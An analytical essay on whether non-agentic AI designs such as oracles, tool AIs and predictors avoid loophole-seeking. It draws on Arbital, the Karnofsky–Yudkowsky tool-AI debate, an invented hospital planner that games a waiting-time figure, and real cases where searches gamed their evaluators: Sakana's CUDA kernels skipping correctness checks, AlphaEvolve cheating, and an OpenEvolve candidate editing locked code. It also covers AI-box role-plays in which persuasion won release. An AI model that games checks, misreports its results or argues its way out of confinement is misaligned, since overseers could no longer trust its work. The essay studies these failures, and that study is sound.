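# Do oracles, tools and other non-agentic AI designs avoid loophole-seeking?

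## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A non-agentic AI design is a plan for an AI system that does difficult intellectual work without choosing its outputs for their effects on the world. Examples include an oracle, which only answers questions; a tool AI, which works out options and leaves the decision to a person; and a pure predictor, which only estimates how likely things are. Researchers have proposed such designs partly to avoid loophole-seeking, which means finding an option that satisfies the letter of a goal or rule while defeating its purpose. When its makers forbid one bad method, a machine that searches for ways to reach a goal tends to find another that is almost the same but not forbidden. A system with no goal to reach would seem to have no need for such workarounds.

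Whether that is true depends on what causes loophole-seeking and on what "non-agentic" means, because people use the term in several ways.

### Why patches fail

The standard illustration is in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). In it, programmers tell an AI to produce human happiness. They catch it planning to give people heroin, so they attach a large penalty to heroin. The AI then plans to give people cocaine, and after more patches it plans to pay humans to hand out the heroin.

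Let $U_i$ be the measure by which the AI ranks its options in round $i$, and $X_i$ the highest-ranking option within its reach. The programmers dislike $X_i$, so they add a penalty $P_i$, giving a new measure $U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$. For a while the top option looks fine. Then the AI becomes more capable, new options come within reach, and the maximum of $U_{i+1}$ falls on the nearest unblocked strategy, an option $X_{i+1}$ that resembles $X_i$ and differs from it by about enough to escape $P_i$. This can happen even if the AI has no spite and no special preference for drugs, because the penalty lowered the scores of a few options without changing what made them score well, so similar options still score well.

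Arbital gives three preconditions for this. First, the AI is a consequentialist, meaning that it picks actions for their consequences, "or is conducting some other search" in which a close neighbour of the blocked option can meet the same criterion. Second, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours. Third, the programmers have no complete specification of what people value in that domain. Tic-tac-toe fails the second precondition, because a programmer who bans the centre square can check the whole board and confirm that no other square does the same job. Chess is too big for that check, but it fails the third precondition. A chess program has an exact test for having won, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of good play. Happiness meets both preconditions, because nobody can list all the relevant options or fully specify what people value.

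The option that survives a patch is often bizarre as well as bad. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, named for the effect it describes, explains that the highest-scoring solution tends to be an extreme case that the designers did not have in mind. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI alignment, suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, replied that such a system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score counts smiles, smaller smiles leave room for more of them, so the highest score comes from making each one as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

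This problem comes from maximising, which is a separate problem from vagueness. The word "smile" covers many things, and a machine that drew one of them at random might well draw an ordinary one. A maximiser instead ranks the candidates and takes the top one, which lies at an edge of the range the word covers. Better wording therefore tends to move the edge without removing it. Suppose someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron and, to prevent a flood, forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It can stay under that limit while building other machines, which then flood the room. Or suppose four buckets of water earn full marks and extra water earns nothing. The AI can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that refill the cauldron over and over.

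Arbital gives another case, important for non-agentic designs, in which a single ranking somewhere inside the system is enough to cause loophole-seeking. An AI that accepts any good-enough plan can still flood the room if the subroutine that suggests plans happens to rank them by how little disk space they take up.

### The argument for removing the agent

If consequentialism is the trouble, the obvious move is to build something that is not a consequentialist. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is working on one such design. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, argue that understanding of any depth can come apart from preferences about how the world unfolds, and that a highly intelligent system with no goal-directedness has no reason to use its powers in any particular direction. Bengio, Richardson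 and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separate honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that shades its predictions to influence events. Stretched to cover oracles and tools as well as predictors, the argument goes like this:

1. Loophole-seeking comes from outcome-directed search, that is, from choosing among options by their expected effects in the world, and from nothing else.
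2. Engineers can build a system that answers, predicts or advises very well and does no outcome-directed search.
3. Putting such a system to use does not wrap an outcome-directed search around it.
4. Therefore such a system, in use, does not seek loopholes.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. All of them are open to doubt.

The phrase "and from nothing else" is hard to reconcile with Arbital's preconditions, which include "some other search" and so leave open whether removing the agent is enough. In the comments under the article, a reader named Paul objected that reasonable people would not build a system to maximise an explicitly defined quantity with penalties added. The author replied that perhaps they really disagreed over whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", and promised to amend the article to cover bounded maximising as well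 as consequentialism. On that account, picking actions for their consequences is only one way to get the problem. A program that ranks a million chair designs by simulated strength need not represent anything outside its simulator, yet if its user bans the winning chair, the runner-up will often be nearly identical and have the same flaw.

In *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a reading-group discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reading of Bostrom is that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. An opposing comment is that someone who runs an ordinary constraint solver (software that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions) can be fairly sure no agent will emerge during the search. Both could be right. A solver may contain no agent and still return an answer that meets every listed condition but is useless or harmful because the list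 left something out.

Premise 2 is about capability. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as debatable whether a system with enough cognitive ability must be an agent, and considers it more likely that people will choose to build agents anyway. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), superhuman performance may not strictly require an agentic system, but economic pressure to reduce human oversight pushes developers toward autonomy.

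*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) describes two ways an oracle can become agentic in use. It can break a goal into parts, write its own intermediate queries, judge the partial results and decide when to stop, without interacting with anything outside itself. It can instead have access to an environment, such as files, databases or the web, that it can inspect and perhaps change. Both kinds look like a plain oracle to the person who sent the question, because all three return a response. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for their own design apply to the predictor and do not stop anyone from making it part of an agentic system.

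### Four things people mean by "non-agentic"

Some of the disagreement is about what "non-agentic" means. People use the word for systems that lack actuators, lack goals, were never rewarded for outcomes in training, or do no internal search. Having one of these properties does not guarantee that a system has any of the others.

An actuator is any part through which a system acts directly on its surroundings, such as a motor, a login to a bank account or a command line. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* defines an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and that people can reach only through text messages. Much of the paper is a warning that these limits provide little security, because text can influence people. Yudkowsky has played a boxed AI in five role-plays, and in three he persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out, although the gatekeepers stood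 to earn $10 by refusing. Five games between humans for small stakes are thin evidence about superintelligence, but they show that text alone can be enough to change what a person decides to do.

Researchers draw this boundary in different places. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) splits a language model's possible outputs into two sets, $A_{\text{text}} \cup A_{\text{action}}$. Text is for someone or something to interpret and does not directly alter anything outside the model, while actions call tools or change an environment. *From AGI to ASI* counts a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are its text, though it has less control and a narrower channel than other agents. The two papers probably differ mainly over whether the indirect effects of text count.

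For Fornasiere and colleagues, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, even though it can act only on the board. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) is not goal-directed if its training only fits its probabilities to the data, but it becomes goal-directed if someone gives one category double weight. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that does not require looking for preferences. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm passes this test because it will change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, while a rock blocking a pipe fails because it will not grow if the pipe widens.

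A thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room. But designers who knew about the swap would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning and conclude that goal-directedness is often a property of the training process and not of the finished system.

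Training automatically adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that the model does better on some objective. In the first stage of training a language model, the objective is to predict the next word or word fragment in human text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or an action and receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The reward can come from human raters, another AI model, or an automatic checker that tests code or mathematics. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys how models do this with all three sources of reward.

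There is some reason, then, to avoid training on outcomes. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned small grid-world safety puzzles into text and gave them to current language models. Each puzzle had a reward the model could observe and a hidden measure of safety. Without any training on the puzzles, the models earned high observed reward but did badly on the hidden measure. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward widened the gap, because the models were already competent enough to lock into a locally rewarding strategy before finding a safer one.

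Yet a system that was never trained on outcomes may still have goals. Human text is full of people pursuing goals, and LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that a model can become goal-directed by learning to imitate that text. The puzzle experiment can't settle how much goal-directedness comes from imitation, because developers have usually put frontier models through reinforcement learning before anyone else tests them.

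Internal search is the hardest of the four to check. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers do no search of their own either. But training could also produce a network that does, toward an objective nobody chose. Input-output behaviour does not settle whether this has happened, because the definition concerns the internal algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues say they do not know whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective.

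The usual names for AI designs don't settle all of these points. An agent selects and carries out actions to bring about outcomes. According to *Superintelligence 15*, another session of the same reading group, Bostrom's oracle only answers questions, and it may or may not be agent-like inside. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defined tool AI in a passage quoted in *Tools versus agents*. A tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter and summarises the calculation for the user, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. People have argued ever since about how much safer this difference makes a tool. A pure predictor returns probabilities or likely continuations, and its training rewards only their fit to data.

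| | Acts directly on the world | Goals | Training rewards outcomes | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Often | Usually |
| Oracle | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Tool AI | No | The user's parameter | Open | Yes, over actions |
| Pure predictor | No | None intended | No | Open |

### Four questions for any design

With so many cells open, the name of a design can't decide whether it avoids loophole-seeking. Four questions get closer.

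1. What is searched? There are two places to look. Training searches through possible parameters, and the finished system may search through answers, plans or designs. A system that does no search when someone uses it may still carry the results of a search that happened earlier.

2. What scores the results? It could be a simulator, a human rater, a record of past events or a measure of human happiness. Any gap between the score and what people wanted is where a loophole can be.

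3. Does the score depend on effects in the world? For the happiness machine it does, so changing the world is how the machine raises its score. For a chess engine it depends only on the board. Forecasting looks like the chess case until the forecast can change the event, as when LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* imagines a Brazilian player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. A "no" here removes the incentive to steer events, but it does not close the gaps in the score itself, and the ranked chairs could exploit those without any effect outside the simulator.

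4. Who acts on the output? A person may read it, doubt it and throw it away, or may carry out a plan too long to check. Ordinary software may also run the output at once and feed the result back as the next question, and then an oracle with no actuators has acquired some.

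## Tool AI: plans that a machine prints and a person carries out

A tool AI works out what to do, and a person decides whether to do it. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that this makes tools much safer than agents. He was explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, the charity where Yudkowsky worked on making advanced AI safe. One of his complaints was that its staff seemed to assume any advanced AI would have to be an agent.

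### A planner without the last step

Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the screen. The program has no incentive to trick the driver, because it isn't designed to maximise anything that would increase if the driver followed its route.

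On Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent start with the same calculation:

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} \hat{P}(A, D)$$

Here $\hat{P}(A, D)$ is the program's prediction, from its data $D$, of how well action $A$ would do on the chosen parameter $P$, and $A^{*}$ is the action with the highest prediction. Only the agent carries out $A^{*}$. The tool gives the user a summary of $A^{*}$, its probable intermediate results, and other actions that scored well. Programmers can have the program summarize $A^{*}$ instead of carrying it out if they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all modern software.

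Karnofsky had sketched the same program a year earlier, in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of each available action from a fixed store of data, and reports the action with the best score. The user can then add constraints and run it again. Tallinn warned about wishes that leave out most of what the wisher cares about. Karnofsky replied that this danger applies to an AI designed to bring about an outcome, while his program was designed only to report.

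He also had answers to two ways a tool might turn into an agent. If it needs more data, it can print a request for the data, along with the reason. If engineers want it to improve its own code, they can run the process for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving them with a new tool. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, added that a tool would only suggest improvements to itself, and people would have to install them.

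Karnofsky accepted that a tool could misread a question and rank the wrong option first, and he had told Tallinn that a greedy or malicious user could do enormous damage with one. But he saw no reason to expect a tool to deliberately mislead users in what it displayed. That is a good argument about the explanation, as long as a fixed routine produces it, but a much weaker one about the plan, because the tool and the agent choose their plans by the same calculation.

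### Yudkowsky's objections

Four years earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky had argued against the related suggestion that an AI which only answers questions would need no goals.

Yudkowsky begins with how hard it is to find good answers. The machine has to decide what to learn, which methods to try, and which of an enormous number of possible replies to give. Few of those replies are good, so something has to steer these choices strongly. He calls whatever steers them a goal, though he doesn't much mind if people use another word. He thinks people overlook it because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though it takes a brain, a watch and the habit of looking at it.

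Strong optimisation has side effects. Natural selection optimised humans only for passing on their genes, but humans ended up with drives of their own and altered much of the Earth's land. So Yudkowsky asks whether the oracle takes into account what will happen when people use its answers, and whether it gives weight to the same consequences as they do, so that it would warn them if they were about to lose something valuable. If it doesn't, people are using powers they could not have invented and may not understand. If it does, its builders have already had to give a machine human values, the problem they hoped to avoid by building an oracle. An oracle that could correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would be as hard to build as that AI.

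He then considers an obvious patch, giving the oracle the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Every option breaks this rule, because a computer's hard drive spins, its gravity moves nearby objects by minute distances, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. If the penalty is infinite, every option scores minus infinity and the machine has no basis for choosing between them. The programmers presumably meant "no effects that matter", but a machine can only apply that rule if it knows what matters to people. Yudkowsky concludes that making an oracle behave as its designers imagine is a large technical problem, not that building one is impossible.

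The opening step proves less than it might seem to, because steering a calculation towards a good answer, as a chess program does, is different from steering the world. Karnofsky complained that the passage was vague and ignored ordinary software, which often searches extensively and still runs as a tool. The question about consequences is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any machine whose advice people follow, whether or not the machine has goals.

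In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) went through the program Karnofsky had sketched and found four components that nobody had said how to build. These would work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without checking every possible plan, and explain the result.

The planning component matters because real searches, such as the one in Google Maps, do not check every possibility. A fast route-finding method can guarantee a route within a known factor of the best one, but which route it returns depends on the details of the algorithm. In an open-ended problem, the printed plan therefore reflects what the search could easily find as well as what the user asked for.

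The plan may also be hard to explain. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, its users may be unable to check how the protein will fold.

Scoring plans partly on whether the user understands them is a natural fix, but it makes the program choose explanations for their effects on a person. Yudkowsky adapts an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program instead scored only the final outcome, it might print falsehoods that led the user to cause that outcome.

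This example doesn't quite apply to Karnofsky's design, which has no step that chooses explanations based on their effects. A comment under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* raises a more relevant question, which is what the prediction function predicts. It could predict what happens if people carry out the plan, or what happens if the program prints it. The wording of the display cannot change the score if the function predicts the results of carrying out the plan, but if it predicts the results of printing it, then printing is itself an action, and the program may rank a plan highly because of how people will react to reading it.

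Karnofsky described a procedure in the comments under the reply. The program computes a plan, prints it and answers questions about it, using fixed routines that don't maximise anything. It contains no code for carrying out the plan. People examine the plan and keep adjusting the program until the plan looks safe and desirable. Then they carry it out by other means and automate more only after many successful rounds.

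Yudkowsky answered that even a fixed routine has to determine which effects to mention. Suppose two plans would get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program with no information that music is valuable may not list the loss, but a program that lists every effect will never finish. Karnofsky replied that developers deal with such problems all the time. Nobody could make sense of Google Maps's raw calculations, he said, but the route map makes the result clear. Yudkowsky responded that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did, but neither of them had evidence on that point.

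Karnofsky's case for an honest display looks weaker for current systems than for the software he had in mind, where programmers could see the planning and the display as separate pieces of code. When someone asks a large language model for a plan, the same trained network usually produces both the plan and the explanation, so there is no fixed display routine to rely on.

### The danger in choosing a plan

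A later form of the objection applies even if the machine displays its plans honestly. It appears in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised dialogue between a blogger, Raemon, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most would fail, and those near the top tend to involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult project. Most ways of acquiring them conflict with something people value, because human values are complicated and a plan can cure cancer without respecting all of them.

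An honest oracle that only prints the top plan in the list may still print one that would do terrible harm, because, in Wentworth's words, "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans".

This argument counts possible plans, but a real program doesn't draw evenly from all of them, and one that learned from human plans might start much closer to acceptable ones. A commenter also pointed out that the same argument can be made with "cure cancer" replaced by "win a chess game against a grandmaster", where it clearly fails, or "take over the galaxy", where it may well succeed. The argument therefore needs to show where between those tasks the danger starts, and the dialogue doesn't do this.

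Another commenter guessed that it depends on how hard the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is hard but isolated, while founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the real world. This seems broadly right, but isolation depends on which plans the program may consider as well as on the subject. A third commenter imagined an oracle that advises a player on how to beat a chess grandmaster and can suggest more than moves on the board. It recommends asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about his affair, and loses on purpose.

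### A hospital that wants shorter waits

An invented example shows how this works without superintelligence or anyone seeking power. A hospital manager asks an AI planner to reduce the recorded waiting time, now an average of 100 days from registration to treatment. The planner predicts how each plan would change that average and prints the plan with the largest predicted cut.

| Plan | Cut in recorded wait | What happens to patients |
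|---|---|---|
| Strike off patients who miss one call | 60% | Many never get treatment |
| Delay registration | 58% | They wait as long as before |
| Reclassify patients | 55% | They wait as long as before |
| Better scheduling | 25% | They get treatment sooner |

Suppose half the patients miss a call. They would have waited 160 days on average, since patients who wait longer get more calls they could miss, and the others wait 40 days. Removing the first group from the list cuts the average from 100 days to 40, even if nobody is treated sooner. Clerks delay registration by leaving each referral in a tray for 58 days before entering it, so the records show a 100-day wait as 42 days. Reclassifying moves the slowest cases into a category that the average leaves out.

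The manager sees the top plan and bans it. The planner runs again and prints the plan to delay registration, which scores only two points less. She bans that too, and the planner again prints the nearest unblocked strategy, reclassification, which scores another three points less.

If she bans reclassification too, better scheduling ranks first, but only because the table has just four rows. A real planner could also consider dropping patients who miss two calls, or counting a phone call from a nurse as treatment. Any such trick that scores above 25% will rank above better scheduling.

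The planner never touches the records, and nothing that happens in the hospital affects it. It still does outcome-directed search, because it ranks plans by their predicted effects on the hospital's figures. An agent with the same scoring function would have picked the same plan. Karnofsky was therefore wrong to think that reporting, by itself, gets round the problem of badly specified wishes, though he was right that it gives the user a chance to notice. (The example assumes that the planner's predictions are accurate. Searches can also exploit errors in the program that does the scoring, which is a separate problem.)

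### What a reader can catch

Review works well for the plan to strike patients off, because the plan is short, the manager knows how hospitals work, and she can see the harm in the instruction itself. She could ban the plan, but it is better to change what the planner measures. If she counts from the date of the doctor's referral and keeps every patient in the figures until treatment, all three tricks stop working. The planner won't resist the change. This is the loop that Karnofsky proposed, and it is an advantage over an agent, which might have struck off hundreds of patients before anyone noticed the flaw. The new measure will also have gaps. For example, the planner might suggest asking family doctors to send their referrals later, but the manager can catch that too.

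All of this assumes that the person reading the plan wants patients to get treatment. Karnofsky expected his planner to be safe if the user had good intentions and let other people check his or her actions. A manager whose bonus depends on the recorded wait might understand the plan to delay registration and carry it out anyway.

Review is much less reliable when the plan looks sensible. Suppose the planner prints an instruction to confirm every patient's contact details before registration. If confirmation takes 58 days, this has the same effect as the plan to delay registration. The printout may cover costs, staffing and the recorded wait but omit the real wait, because nobody asked for it. The manager would then not learn about the real wait from the printout, just as the grandmother's family did not hear about the music collection.

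A planner of this kind has no motive to hide the flaw, but repeatedly rejecting its plans can still produce one whose flaw is hidden. If the manager keeps rerunning the program until she sees a plan she likes, the procedure returns the highest-scoring plan that she doesn't reject. Her rejections remove only the tricks she can see. Karnofsky's instruction to keep adjusting the program until the plan appears safe has the same weakness, unless people also fix the reason the bad plans scored well.

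Raemon makes two replies in the dialogue to a researcher who promises to inspect the plans. The researcher may be unable to tell which plans are harmful, and may have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Some simple arithmetic shows how these problems combine. Let $g$ be the share of printed plans that are good. Suppose the reader accepts every good plan and mistakenly accepts a fraction $m$ of the bad ones. Then the share of accepted plans that are bad is

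$$\frac{m(1-g)}{g + m(1-g)}$$

With a careful reader who catches 95% of bad plans, so that $m = 0.05$, the results are as follows.

| Good plans among those printed | Plans read for each one accepted | Accepted plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 10% | 7 | 31% |
| 1% | 17 | 83% |

Wentworth suspects that many people imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding that about half are reasonable. If they are right, review works quite well. If only one plan in a hundred is good, the same reader has to review 17 plans for each one accepted, and five out of six accepted plans are bad. Much of the disagreement about human review is about the value of $g$, which nobody has measured for a planner working on something like cancer. The value of $m$ is also uncertain, and it probably rises as plans get longer and readers get tired.

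People could reduce the work of review by checking less. Karnofsky suggested skipping some steps once experience had shown that they were unnecessary. That makes sense for checks that catch common mistakes that show up quickly, but it is riskier for checks that catch rare ones, because a long run of acceptable plans may include none of those mistakes.

Developers could instead train the planner to print only plans that seem reasonable. Raemon isn't sure whether this would help or make things worse, since the training might favour plans whose flaws don't show. This is a general problem with answers shaped to win human approval.

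### Asking for ordinary plans, or for facts

The hospital manager could have asked for a plan that cut the wait enough, or for the sort of plan a competent manager would normally propose, since she didn't need the best-scoring one.

Asking for enough is close to Tallinn's suggestion in Karnofsky and Tallinn. He argues that a powerful optimiser is safe only if it and its subsystems aim for a sufficient amount of some quantity, not the largest possible amount. But a target of 20% would not protect the hospital, because all four plans meet it and the planner's choice would depend on the order in which it finds them.

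Asking for an ordinary plan works better, because people commonly propose improved scheduling but not striking off half the patients. The manager gets a 25% cut instead of a 60% cut, but loses nothing because the larger cut would have helped nobody. The protection is incomplete, since some managers under pressure do manipulate their figures, and a planner that copied typical behaviour might copy that too.

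The greater difficulty is with problems that ordinary plans don't solve. Doctors already have the ordinary plans for cancer, so someone who wants a cure has to ask for an unusual one. That plan will be less like what people usually do, which gives the user less reason to trust it. In the dialogue, Raemon similarly concludes that alignment is hard precisely when the task is hard, because the user then needs a powerful plan.

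The manager could also ask for information instead of plans, such as how many appointments went unused last month or how long it usually takes to fill a cancelled slot, and work out for herself what to change. The program would then have no plans to rank, so it couldn't put a harmful one first. Its answers might still be wrong or incomplete, but that is a smaller problem than having it search for whatever changes the figure most.

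A question can ask for a plan even if it is worded as a question of fact. For example, "Which change to the booking rules would reduce the recorded wait most?" has a factual answer, and that answer is a plan. A rule that restricts the program to stating facts therefore has to exclude any question that the program can answer only by ranking actions by their effects.

Tallinn doubted that it was safe to ask an oracle even for plain facts. He asked what it would do with a very hard question, such as whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and what would guarantee that its work had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky's answer to this kind of worry was that the program would only calculate from the data and hardware it already had. That is persuasive for a program that people wrote and can read, but weaker for a trained network, because its developers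 can't directly see what its internal calculations are aimed at, even though they can control what it has access to.

Restricting the tool to facts also removes much of its appeal, because a manager who asks only for facts has to work out the better schedule herself. Companies that want the planning done for them may prefer an agent anyway.

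## Design searches that exploit their own scoring programs

The hospital planner's predictions were accurate, and its harmful plans would have cut the recorded wait. But scoring programs also make mistakes, and a search that tries thousands of candidates tends to return the ones the scorer is most wrong about. This happens in software that nobody would call an agent, such as programs that look for better circuits, mathematical objects or computer code.

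### Generate, score, keep, vary

Most design searches run the same loop. The program generates candidates, scores them, keeps the best and makes altered copies of those. It then scores the copies and repeats the process until time runs out. In older evolutionary searches, the alterations are random, and researchers call the scoring rule a fitness function.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to make the alterations. The model receives some of the better programs so far, along with any advice from the user, and writes new versions. An evaluator, a fixed piece of code that the user normally supplies, runs each version and gives it a numerical score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. The candidates were usually small search programs. Each had a fixed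 time, perhaps 100 seconds, to look for a good object, such as a tight arrangement of spheres, and received the score of the best object it found.

The score in this loop depends only on what happens when the evaluator runs the candidate. That is enough to produce loopholes, even though nothing in the loop predicts what people will do with the winning design.

### Exploits from random changes

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolutionary searches surprised them. Several concern GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by altering it at random and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. In one, researchers gave GenProg a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg returned a program that always outputs an empty list, which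 passes because it has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a target stored in text files. One candidate deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring function then gave perfect scores to that candidate and to the others. The deletion came from a random change, not from a goal of removing the evidence. The evaluator has to run a program to score it, and a running program can alter the machine that does the scoring. Whether such a search affects anything outside itself therefore depends partly on how well its operators have isolated it.

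We can't tell from these stories how often searches go wrong, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search that used real electronics to find an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady frequency, in this case 25 kHz. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways through programmable switches and measured the output. Rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to start from, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was noise.

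Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, using the board's printed tracks as an aerial. These signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The measurements were accurate, but Layzell had rewarded strong output because it was a useful step towards an oscillator, and amplifying radio signals also produced strong output.

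### GPU code that did no work

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which searches for faster kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the computing for AI. Language models write the kernels, and an evaluator times each one and checks that it gives the right answer. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed speeds 10 to 100 times those of PyTorch, the standard software for this work.

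Outside readers then examined the kernels and could not confirm the claims. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana AI admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel tests, describes an exploit of this sort. The evaluator runs trusted code to get the right answer, then runs the new kernel and reads its output from memory. If the computer reuses the trusted answer's memory for the kernel's output, a kernel that does nothing leaves that answer in place, and the evaluator counts it as the kernel's output. The kernel then appears correct and extremely fast.

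Sakana AI's revised results were much more modest. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The search also found real improvements, producing kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on a stricter set of tests that Lange and colleagues built with varied inputs and starting conditions.

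Other researchers have had to clean up the original results before using them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000. For each problem, its reviewing program starts with the fastest kernel marked correct. If that kernel games the test, the program rejects it and checks the next fastest.

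Closing the memory loophole leaves others open. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports kernels that did their work where the timer could not detect it. Others computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned the stored copy in the timed runs. Some returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the evaluator compared it with the right answer, after timing had ended.

### AlphaEvolve and leaky verifiers

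Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. One cause was a verifier that checked only a limited number of points for a condition that should have held everywhere. For example, a function that must never be negative could dip below zero between those points and still pass.

The clearest case came from the first problem they tried. They wanted a function $f$ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

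$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals by sampling the function at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions for which these estimates were badly wrong, so the functions got impossibly high scores.

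Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. A computer can integrate those exactly, so irregularity would no longer raise the score. This would fix the score itself, so they wouldn't need to penalise each strange function as it turned up. The same restriction had worked on related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved on the best previous results.

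The problem has persisted as people have gained experience. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and calls reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. One evolved program defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Having a language model check each experiment's design for known weaknesses beforehand helped, but new exploits still commonly appeared during the runs.

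*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar case with OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. The researchers wanted a rule for which stored results a language model should discard to save memory. The search returned a program that did nothing. It scored well because the evaluator never checked that the list of items to keep fit the memory budget. The researchers added that check. They also found a candidate that gained the same kind of advantage by changing code they had meant to lock. It could do this because OpenEvolve did not enforce the lock and its standard instructions to the language model did not mention it.

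### How selection amplifies a rare loophole

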